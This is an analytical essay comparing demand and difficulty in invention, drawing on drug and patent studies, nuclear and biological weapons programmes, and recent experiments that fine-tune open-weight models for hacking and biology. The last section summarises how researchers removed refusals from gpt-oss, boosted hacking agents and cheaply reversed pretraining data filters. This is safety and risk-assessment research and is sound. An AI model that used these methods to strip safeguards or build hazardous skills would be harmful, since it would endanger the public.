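Ley, Stucki and Woerter compared industries across 18 rich countries over 30 years and found a slower response to energy prices, with larger effects at longer lags. Higher prices increased the ratio of green to other inventions by more than they increased the number of green ones. This implies that other inventions fell slightly, so part of the response was again a shift from other inventions to green ones.

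| Study | What changed demand | What the researchers counted | Elasticity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing of the US population | New non-generic drugs | 3.8 for the potential market, about 1 for actual use | Research starts 10–20 years ahead |
| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income in 14 countries | Drugs with new active ingredients | 0.23 | Uses expected revenue over a drug's life |
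| Popp | Energy prices | US energy patents | About 0.35 | Over half the effect within five years |
| Ley and colleagues | Energy prices | Green patents | 0.34 | Uses average prices over the previous five years |
| Aghion and colleagues | Fuel prices, including tax | Car patents | About 1 for clean, −0.6 for combustion engines | Two-year lag |

An elasticity of 0.34 means that doubling energy prices increases green patents by about 27 per cent. Demand clearly affects invention in all five studies, but in most of them invention grows proportionally less than demand.

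British mills depended on cotton from the southern United States until the American Civil War cut off most of the supply. They turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare. W. Walker Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that inventors quickly patented more machinery suited to Indian cotton. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton then recovered to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was now relatively more plentiful. The theory of directed technical change predicts this result if mills can easily substitute one kind of cotton for the other. The inventors were improving existing types of machine, and the response took a few years.

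Research can also respond slowly because scientists are reluctant to change subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied US National Institutes of Health grants for particular topics and found that biomedical researchers needed substantial expected funding to move even a small distance from their previous work. Similarly, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found in *Induced innovation, inventors and the energy transition* that most of the additional clean energy patents prompted by changes in natural gas prices came from inventors who already worked on clean energy. A field with few specialists may therefore respond weakly at first, even to a large increase in funding.

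### Crash programmes

In 1941 the US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to develop weapons and medicines for the Second World War. It spent more than half a billion dollars through over 2,200 contracts. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that this spending created clusters of invention that lasted into at least the 1970s and permanently shifted American patenting towards the technologies OSRD had funded.

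Many of OSRD's successes began with something that already worked. British scientists had brought over a device that made compact, powerful radar possible, and researchers at Oxford had shown that penicillin could treat infections. American companies then learned to grow the penicillin mould in huge tanks, and had enough for the Allied armies by 1944. Chemists in the same war effort also tried to make penicillin synthetically, but failed, and John Sheehan managed it only in 1957. The military urgently needed penicillin from either method, although success with the mould made a synthetic version less urgent towards the end of the war. Demand was still similar enough to make this a close comparison between an easier problem and a harder one.

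In *What Drives Innovation? Lessons from COVID-19 R&D* (2022), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that a disease with a 10 per cent larger market tends to have about 5 per cent more clinical trials (an elasticity of about 0.5). COVID-19 had 7 to 20 times as many trials as that relationship predicts. New trials across all diseases increased by 38 per cent in 2020, and trials for diseases other than COVID-19 fell little. Public institutions ran about 70 per cent of the COVID-19 trials, so sales were not the only incentive.

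Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genome. Scientists had already done much of the work in this case too. They had spent decades learning to deliver genetic instructions with messenger RNA, and had found a way to stabilise the relevant protein of a related coronavirus. Dexamethasone, the first drug shown to reduce deaths from the disease, dated from the 1950s.

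### Large demand that failed

In April 1984, soon after scientists identified the virus that causes AIDS, the US health secretary Margaret Heckler hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Funders have since spent more than $10 billion on HIV vaccine research, but no vaccine has been licensed. A large American trial showed no protection in 2003. Merck stopped giving its vaccine in 2007 after it failed to prevent infection. In 2009 a trial in Thailand reported 31 per cent fewer infections among vaccinated people, but a South African trial of a similar approach found no benefit in 2020. Johnson & Johnson's two large trials failed in 2021 and 2023.

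There was plenty of demand for both HIV treatment and prevention, and drugs met it when vaccines could not. Many of the people who most need a vaccine live in poor countries, which may have limited commercial demand for one, but governments and charities provided much of the money. Over the same period, companies developed dozens of HIV drugs. The first was AZT, which the FDA approved in 1987. It already existed when HIV appeared, because a chemist had made it in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. In 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents nearly all infections.

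The lack of a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease is harder to explain by weak demand, because the disease is common in rich countries and such a drug would earn a fortune. Jeffrey Cummings, Travis Morstorf and Kate Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 clinical trials between 2002 and 2012. Of the 244 compounds tested, one reached the market, a failure rate of 99.6 per cent. That compound, memantine, treats symptoms without stopping the disease, and doctors in Germany had been using it since the 1980s.

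Progress against Alzheimer's disease came later and was modest. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, which removes a protein called amyloid from the brain and slowed decline by 27 per cent in an 18-month trial. Researchers had been trying to treat the disease by targeting amyloid since the 1990s, and some critics blame the earlier failures on the field's focus on that one idea. If they are right, large demand attracted effort, but much of it went in an unproductive direction.

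### Did demand pull out what was nearly ready?

The successes suggest that demand leads to inventions that are already nearly ready. Shelved vaccines, AZT and wartime penicillin all fit this pattern. But if "nearly ready" only means that a project later worked, no case could disprove the explanation. A fair test needs judgements of readiness made before the outcome was known.

In 1985 the US Institute of Medicine listed diseases for which a new or improved vaccine seemed technically possible within a decade. Finkelstein used nine of them as a comparison group. Eight had no approved vaccine when her data began in 1983. By the time she published in 2004, hepatitis A, rotavirus and Haemophilus influenzae type b had one, but the other five, including herpes and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), did not. The list required a vaccine to offer substantial health benefits, so people presumably wanted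 these vaccines, though perhaps not enough to pay for them. Even if weak demand explains some of the delay, the experts seem to have been too optimistic about what was technically possible.

Reaching late-stage development isn't a reliable sign of readiness either. Cummings and his co-authors counted 83 Alzheimer's trials in the final phase before approval. Johnson & Johnson built its HIV vaccines and its COVID-19 vaccine on the same carrier virus, and only the COVID-19 vaccine worked. The company had the money, the factories and a delivery method it knew how to use, but it had no way to make the immune system stop HIV.

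COVID-19 differed from the failures in two ways that were visible beforehand. Most people recover from COVID-19, which shows that an immune system can clear the virus, whereas almost nobody clears HIV naturally and nobody recovers from Alzheimer's. Researchers also learned within months whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked, because so many people were catching the disease. An Alzheimer's trial typically follows patients for a year and a half or more, and animal tests are a poor substitute. A working example and quick feedback both make a problem easier, as they do in reinforcement learning. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, though, and a different selection might weaken it.

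Which technologies are nearly ready also changes over time, partly because of demand. RSV vaccines arrived in 2023, about a decade after researchers worked out how to hold one of the virus's proteins in the right shape. Much of that research took place at an American government centre founded mainly to develop an HIV vaccine, and the same approach later helped with COVID-19 vaccines. Demand for an HIV vaccine didn't produce one, but it led to research that made other vaccines possible.

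### The limits of drug and patent counts

All these elasticities describe marginal responses in fields where invention was already feasible. Acemoglu and Linn's method removes every permanent difference between drug categories, including how hard each disease is to treat. This helps isolate the effect of demand, but it also means the method can't compare the importance of demand and difficulty. Finkelstein included only diseases with at least one clinical trial, and left out HIV because public policy towards it kept changing. Dubois and colleagues couldn't measure revenue in markets where no drug had appeared. Their statistical correction assumes that these markets would follow the same pattern as the others.

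Elasticities are also unreliable for very large changes. If a market grew tenfold, an elasticity of 0.23 would imply about 70 per cent more drugs, an elasticity of 1 would imply ten times as many, and an elasticity of 4 would imply ten thousand times as many. Researchers would run out of feasible ideas long before reaching the last figure. Elasticities don't give the probability of a first success either, because a disease with no treatments starts from zero drugs, and any percentage increase on zero is zero.

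AI skills could respond more strongly to demand than drugs do. A drug takes over a decade to develop, while a company can sometimes train a model for a new skill in weeks. The same engineers can often use the same methods and computers for the next skill, so the cost of changing subjects, which Myers measured, may be lower in AI. Skills that depend on laboratory results or scarce experts probably respond to demand more as drugs do.

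AI capabilities are also harder to count than drugs or patents. An FDA approval has a date, whereas a model's skill improves gradually and its measured level depends on the test. Companies publish patents to protect their inventions, but a company that gives a model a hazardous skill may not disclose it or even know about it. Unplanned results are also probably much more common in AI training than in drug research, and an estimate of how research follows its intended market would miss them. Acemoglu and Linn mention Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina, as an exception to the rule that drug companies find roughly what they look for.

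## What nuclear and biological weapons programmes show

Unlike counts of drugs and patents, the history of weapons programmes includes weapons that many countries could have built but never did. Political scientists have long asked whether countries without nuclear weapons lack the means to build them (difficulty) or the motive (demand).

### Means or motive

Many early analysts believed in a technological imperative, the idea that a country able to build nuclear weapons will sooner or later do so. Before China had a bomb, Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported a warning from Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee that progress with the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, had brought weapons material within reach of many nations. If the imperative is right, more countries should build nuclear weapons each time they become easier to build.

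*The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (Meyer, 1984) tested this statistically. Meyer modelled the industry and expertise that a bomb required, estimated the cost, and compared countries' abilities with their governments' decisions to start a programme. He also tested a rival explanation based on incentives and disincentives, such as a hostile neighbour or a protective ally. Ability predicted the decisions poorly. Meyer counted 34 countries that could have built a bomb, several times the number that had, and concluded that political and military factors explained which countries went ahead.

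The number of capable countries depends on the definition, and is 69 if any civil nuclear programme counts. *Hedging Our Bets*, by Whitlark and Mehta, counts only countries with a working plant that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Thirty-two states have met that standard at some time, and 10 have obtained nuclear weapons. Civil nuclear power, like commercial AI training, produces some of the dangerous capability as a by-product. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by Nicholas Miller, accepts that energy programmes make a country technically more capable, but argues that people have overstated the link to weapons. A country with a civil programme is more likely to be caught if it tries to build a bomb, and has more to lose from sanctions.

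So the ability to build a bomb isn't enough to make a country build one. Ability could still matter a great deal across all countries, since most could not have made a bomb when Meyer wrote. Later researchers tried to measure the effects of ability and motive together, calling them opportunity (a country's technical and economic means) and willingness (its reasons for wanting the weapon).

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and recorded when each began to explore nuclear weapons, to pursue them and to possess them. They used hazard models, which estimate the risk that a country enters a stage in a given year if it hasn't done so yet. A common form is

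h = h₀ × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀ is a baseline risk, each *x* is a characteristic of the country and each *b* is the strength of its effect. The effects multiply. If industrial capacity made a programme 5 times as likely and a military rivalry made it 4 times as likely, a country with both would have 20 times the risk of a country with neither. Singh and Way found that economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy all went with proliferation. Development mainly reflects opportunity, and the other three mainly reflect willingness.

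Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, separated the decision to start from success. The chance that a country has nuclear weapons is

P(weapons) = P(programme) × P(weapons | programme)

and a factor can affect either part. They built an index of seven ingredients of a weapons programme, including uranium deposits, electricity and trained engineers. Security concerns and technological capability both helped to explain which countries had programmes. Security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons. Countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, though this may partly be because countries that don't want a bomb sign more readily.

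These findings are compatible with Meyer's. If a country needs both means and motive to build a bomb, means will help explain why France differs from Chad, and motive why France differs from Sweden. But hazard models fit this idea imperfectly, because in them a strong enough motive can make up for having no physicists, whereas in reality the chance of a bomb would stay near zero.

The data are also limited. PNNL, an American government laboratory, had to test its forecasting model on past years because so few states are in any stage of proliferation at one time. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) tested the explanations in this literature and found that most failed to account robustly for which countries had sought the bomb. It is therefore safer to conclude that both means and motive matter than to trust any estimate of their relative importance.

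### The falling cost of a centrifuge

If building the bomb became much easier and few new countries obtained it, that would be stronger evidence than a regression on a handful of cases. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this has happened. He concludes from the history of 20 countries that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

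He describes many cases in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). American and British teams that started in 1960 had no relevant experience and never more than 15 technical staff, yet each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's team began with three people, never exceeded six and took almost six years, the longest of any independent programme on record. Programmes with known dates took 25 months on average. Fourteen of the 20 countries reached a level suitable for weapons without foreign help.

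The cost of enrichment fell just as far. An early American enrichment plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By 2014, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million, according to a passage on Kemp's findings reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Obtaining enriched uranium had been the most expensive part of making a weapon, though not the only part.

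Most of the countries that could enrich uranium did not go on to build a bomb. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that they seem satisfied with having the option, and that most would rather keep their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States. In the terms of the threshold rule, building a bomb became technically easy enough for many governments, but the political penalty left few of them wanting one.

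Critics dispute how many countries could have built centrifuges without help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* concludes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not, and relied on illicit foreign purchases. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran started before they received help, and that the design the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole from the Netherlands was so hard to make that it probably slowed Pakistan down. Nobody can observe what Pakistan would have done without that design. However, many of Kemp's independent successes were in rich industrial countries that never built a bomb, such as Sweden, Japan and the Netherlands. The countries that most wanted a bomb tended to have weaker industries, so the claim "within reach of nearly all states" is least certain for the states that matter most.

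### Programmes that had money and failed

Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, starts from the fact that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with Kemp's argument, because later programmes should have been faster if the technology kept getting easier. In *Botching the Bomb*, an article from the same year, Hymans counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

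Hymans blames the way rulers of states with weak institutions manage their scientists. In his account, these rulers interfere with the work, threaten the scientists, set impossible deadlines and reward loyalty over competence, which destroys the professional standards that a long technical project depends on. Iraq had oil money and foreign-trained physicists, but it had not produced enough material for one bomb when war ended its project in 1991. China was much poorer and in political turmoil in the early 1960s, yet it tested a bomb in 1964. Hymans attributes this largely to officials who protected the scientists from politics.

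Other things also changed after 1970. Supplier countries tightened export controls, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Several of the later projects therefore failed partly because governments lacked the will to continue or because other countries worked to stop them. Seventeen projects are too few for any statistical method to separate these causes from bad management.

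Kemp conceded to MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that their own institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. These states may also want the bomb more than others do. Way and Weeks (2012) argue that personalist regimes, in which one leader holds most of the power, have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and face fewer constraints. If Hymans is also right, the governments that most want nuclear weapons are often the worst at developing them. In that case, demand and difficulty rise together, and a simple comparison of countries will understate the effect of each.

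Good management doesn't guarantee success either. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money in 1941 as the method it eventually used. It gave the work to a single laboratory, which could not make the centrifuges reliable, and dropped them in 1944. The Americans took this failure as proof that centrifuges were not worth the effort. Engineers working in the Soviet Union solved the problem in the early 1950s, mostly with techniques that had existed since around 1900, according to Kemp.

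A failed programme is therefore evidence about one organisation's attempt, and only indirectly about the technology. The amount required, *C*, differs between organisations and includes skills that take time to develop even with funding.

### Biology and practised hands

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It expanded the programme in the 1970s, after signing the treaty that bans such weapons, and hid much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated the total staff at about 60,000. The programme could draw on the country's universities, research institutes and factories for two decades. It produced weapons, and in 1979 an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people.

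Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, nevertheless judges the Soviet programme's results modest for the effort. She interviewed former weapons scientists and argues that much of their knowledge was tacit, meaning that they had learned it by practice and could not fully write it down. Because it was held by teams as much as by individuals, a team in a new place often had to learn it again, even with the original documents. Soviet secrecy made knowledge even harder to transfer, because institutes working on related problems could not freely share their findings. A large budget paid for many scientists and buildings but could not ensure that knowledge passed between them.

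Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-known case of a private group with money and a clear wish to kill. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and by most estimates hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The sect had also tried several times in the preceding years to attack people with biological agents, but caused no known deaths.

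*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines how the sect pursued biological and chemical weapons. Most earlier writing had concentrated on the chemical attacks or the sect's strange beliefs, but Danzig's team interviewed leading members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. At the report's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that biology requires a "hands-on feel" for laboratory work, whereas a trained chemist can get further by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

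Comparing Aum's chemical and biological programmes is more informative than comparing Aum with Moscow. The same leaders, with the same money and intentions, killed people with a chemical weapon and failed with biological ones, so a lack of demand can't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because each programme depended heavily on one or two scientists, and the chemical work also fell far short of the leaders' plans. Danzig and his colleagues found that the sect's rigid hierarchy made both programmes easy to start and hard to judge honestly, much as Hymans describes for states. They also warned that a group that survives its failures can try again.

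Aum's attack helped convince several prominent Americans that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism (2019)* revisited those predictions roughly 25 years after the sect was active, and no attack on the predicted scale had occurred. The need for tacit knowledge may explain this, but so may the small number of groups that want to carry out such an attack.

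### Missing cases

Case histories are useful for showing that something was possible and which obstacle stopped a particular project. They are much less useful for estimating a success rate, because the cases historians can study are not a representative sample.

Some cases are missing because they stayed secret. American intelligence learned of the first large Soviet centrifuge plant some 34 years after it opened, and Libya's programme went undetected for about 16. If historians miss successes like these, they will overestimate the difficulty. Small failures are probably even easier to miss, and missing them leads historians to underestimate it. Kemp warns against drawing lessons only from recent cases of proliferation, but all 20 countries in his own sample succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. Fourteen of them managed without help, but because the sample includes only successes, this doesn't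 mean that a country working alone has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. The average of 25 months also leaves out any team that gave up.

Abandoned programmes are hard to classify. Sweden seriously explored building a bomb and stopped in the 1960s, when it had much of the necessary expertise. Counting it as a technical failure would make bombs look harder to build than they are. Programmes that never started leave no record. If governments that expect to fail don't try, the observed programmes belong disproportionately to countries with good prospects. Singh and Way reduce this problem by including countries that never showed interest, but they still have to infer from public evidence which countries were interested and when.

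Even the date of a programme's success depends partly on how success is defined. Hymans writes that American intelligence agencies at first asked whether North Korea would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s, they were inferring that it had weapons because they thought it had enough material and the intention to use it. Dating success from when a country has enough material makes its programme look faster than dating it from the first test.

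### What changes when a capability can be copied

The spread of centrifuges offers limited evidence of what happens when technical knowledge becomes public. Between 1958 and 1960 the US government published reports by an engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge. It then tried to classify the subject worldwide, but within a decade nine countries had successful programmes, and Kemp found that most of the new programmes had used the reports. The reports saved them much of the research, but each country still had to recruit engineers, build the machines and keep a plant running.

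A trained AI model is easier to pass on than weapons expertise. Anyone who obtains its weights has its skills, including whatever it learned by trial and error that its developers could not have written down. Creating a hazardous capability can therefore cost millions of times more than acquiring it second-hand. The badly run state Hymans describes had to develop nuclear weapons by its own efforts. With an open-weight model, the same state needs only one competent developer elsewhere to have succeeded, plus enough computers and skill to run the model. Bad management would still hinder a group that had to train a frontier model itself, since that also takes experienced teams and a long series of experiments.

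The small number of nuclear powers is also weak evidence that people will leave a cheap, easily copied AI capability unused. Governments could press a few dozen capable states to stop short of building a bomb, partly because each had trade and alliances to lose. Thousands of anonymous users of a downloaded model have less to lose and are harder to find.

The historical evidence on tacit knowledge applies more directly to biology. A copied model can do everything the original can do on a computer, but the laboratory trial with novices suggests that the person doing the experiment still needs practical skill. A model that can watch an experiment and correct mistakes as they happen might replace some of the teaching that Soviet scientists had to do in person. None of the historical programmes had anything comparable, so we can't infer from their failures how much it would help.

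## Experiments that train models for hazardous skills

Researchers can take an AI model that lacks a hazardous skill, pay for targeted training and test the model again. Historical cases don't allow this kind of experiment, since nobody can rerun Iraq's bomb programme with better managers. Since 2025 several groups have run such experiments for hacking and biology, mostly on open-weight models, which outsiders can train further.

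### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning, which means training a released model further to make it as capable as possible at something harmful. They kept the resulting models private.

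OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. That budget is hypothetical, not what OpenAI spent, and it is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. At $4 an hour, that would cost about $8.4 million, so even $1 million would buy about 12 per cent as much computing as the original training.

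The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version for biology and another for hacking.

Researchers trained the biology version on expert questions and taught it to search the web while answering. Its scores rose substantially on several tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had added training data for that task. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three.

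Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Removing refusals reveals knowledge the model already had, and browsing lets it look up information it lacks. The improvement therefore mostly reflects the elicitation gap and is weak evidence that training can create a missing skill.

The hacking version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly from high-school and university competitions. On the professional-level challenges, which the researchers held out for the final test, it scored slightly higher than the original model, but the difference was within the error bars, and it scored 3 percentage points lower than o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps to reach a goal. Every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers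 gave it hints.

Other methods did no better. The researchers had gpt-oss imitate successful runs by a forerunner of o3 and let it choose the best of several next steps, but none of these methods added more than 4 points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

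Removing refusals did not improve gpt-oss's results on the hacking tasks, because it had never refused them. Browsing made almost no difference, because the model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts and found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most of the failures that the researchers examined were in general agent skills, which a model needs to carry out a long task on a computer by itself, and had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, neglected hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that some extra training on security changed little.

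If they are right, difficulty limited how well gpt-oss could hack. The model lacked an ability that AI companies were already spending heavily to improve for ordinary customers, and training on hacking puzzles could not make up for it.

Other explanations are possible, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and others have had better results with software that divides a task among several agents. Some of the error bars were several points wide, so the test could have missed a modest gain from the training. OpenAI also had a reason to prefer a small effect, since the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

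METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was one of the outside reviewers that examined the method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent, including one to train on biology data that more closely resembled a key test of protocol errors.

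The sixth was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability, the risk level that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss had not reached. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore judge much of the training method, but not how far the model was from OpenAI's threshold.

METR also notes that the study left out the case where a biology start-up retrains the model heavily for its own work and publishes the new weights, which others could then train further. This matters because people who want a useful skill may have far more money to spend than people who want to cause harm. The 14-day limit matters for a similar reason. OpenAI tested what an expert team could do with a modest collection of tasks, but a company that wanted hacking skills for a product could spend a year building thousands of tasks.

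### Why a much cheaper experiment gained more

In the same year, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported a result that seems to contradict OpenAI's. The researchers raised a hacking agent's score by more than 40 per cent with eight H100 GPU-hours of computing, which cost less than $36.

Most of that gain came without training the model. The researchers compared five ways of improving the agent: trying again, allowing more steps per try, having the model revise its own prompt after each failure, fine-tuning it on its own successes, and having it redesign its scaffold. Revising the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, worked best. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful runs helped on new tasks, but the whole process took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours and left little time for repeated attempts.

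The 40 per cent is also a relative gain. The agent initially solved 58 per cent of the tasks in a single try, so a 40 per cent improvement raises that to about 81 per cent, a gain of 23 percentage points. If it had started at 10 per cent, the same relative gain would have been only 4 points.

The two studies also counted tries differently. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues used a single try as their baseline, whereas OpenAI's baseline counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 tries succeeded. This explains much of the disagreement, because most of the benefit that Wei, Stroebl and colleagues found came from repeated tries, which OpenAI's baseline already included. Ten tries with revised prompts left an average of 6.7 of the 36 test tasks unsolved, compared with 7.3 for ten ordinary tries.

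Their tasks were also much easier. They came from a competition for high-school students, and OpenAI no longer reports results at that level in its model card because they indicate so little about risk. The same agent rarely succeeded on harder challenges. In an average run it solved 6.5 of 200 tasks from a university competition and 2.6 of 40 from professional ones. Retrying and fine-tuning on successes both work best when a model already succeeds fairly often, as this one did on the easy tasks.

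The starting models also differed. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It often got stuck repeating the same command, a fault that a revised prompt can sometimes fix. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use tools and work through long problems, so many of the easy improvements had already been made. Further training on a skill probably adds less when a model has already had a lot of related training. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains.

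Wei, Stroebl and colleagues make a good case that attackers will invest in hacking agents, since a break-in can be worth far more than $36. But an attacker can retry freely only when the target can be reset, as with a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. On a live system, repeated failures may lock an account or alert the defenders. Fine-tuning has an advantage there because the attacker can do it beforehand and then make a single, better attempt.

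### Training open models on security tasks

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) better isolates the effect of training, because it compares scores from single attempts. The researchers, at Monash University and Amazon, assembled 658 capture-the-flag challenges that a model can practise on. They ran two stronger open-weight models on the challenges, kept 486 successful runs, and fine-tuned smaller models to imitate them.

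The smaller models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, gained up to 9.9 percentage points over strong baselines. The best one solved 31.9 per cent of the test challenges in a single try. Targeted training had a real effect, and it took few examples. But the researchers describe their best model as rivalling DeepSeek-V3-0324, one of the two models it had learned from. The training may therefore have passed on an existing skill without extending what the strongest models could do.

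Training on examples from a stronger model helped these smaller models but not gpt-oss. The most likely reason is again the earlier training, since gpt-oss had probably already learned much of what it could from such examples. This is only a plausible explanation, because the examples came from different models and the tests differed.

Setting up one old challenge so that a model can practise on it can take even an experienced person up to an hour. Zhuo and colleagues also automated this work with a language model, and the finished system takes half a second per challenge on average. About 98 per cent of the resulting environments passed every check in three separate runs. Improvements in models' ordinary programming therefore make it easier to train a model for hacking, even if they don't directly make the model better at hacking.

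In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo and colleagues avoid the environments by fine-tuning open models on 9,464 security runs simulated without a real system. They say that training on thousands of such runs can close the gap between open and proprietary models, but that generating them takes a lot of computing and the runs' accuracy is hard to check.

### Removing knowledge and buying it back

In some experiments, researchers leave a dangerous subject out of a model's pretraining data, confirm that the model lacks the related skill, and then measure how much more training it needs to learn that skill. They can also train an otherwise identical model on all the data for comparison. If that model has the skill, they know that a model of this size can learn it, which is usually the hardest thing to establish about a missing capability.

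In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents to exclude biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about that biology, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well on other subjects.

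The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid a method that only suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it, but brought back nothing in the filtered models. This is good evidence that their knowledge was missing and not just hidden.

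Replacing the missing knowledge still took little training. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion in the models' original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 for somebody who already had suitable text and the expertise to use it. The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a relevant passage, as it might if the model had a search tool.

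Developers also filter the data of specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Two groups tried to restore some of the missing ability, as reported in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). Maiwald and colleagues instead trained their own protein models, with and without viral data.

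| Study | Amount of retraining | How much ability returned |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, Che and colleagues | 0.72 GPU-hours | The model predicted sequences from a closely related species about as well as permitted ones, but more distant groups improved much less or not at all |
| Wei, Che and colleagues | 28.9 GPU-hours | Average correlation with measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |
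| Black and colleagues | 110 viral genomes | 0.59 on a prediction test where guessing scores 0.5 and a specialised tool 0.8 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | At most 20 GPU-hours, or $79 | Almost all |

The Evo 2 results look weaker partly because the researchers used little data or computing power. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of sequence that the model could read at once, which may have damaged the model. Nobody has trained Evo 2 on all the viruses, so 0.59 could be most of what such a model would achieve or only a small part. Maiwald and colleagues had that kind of comparison, which makes their study the most informative of the three.

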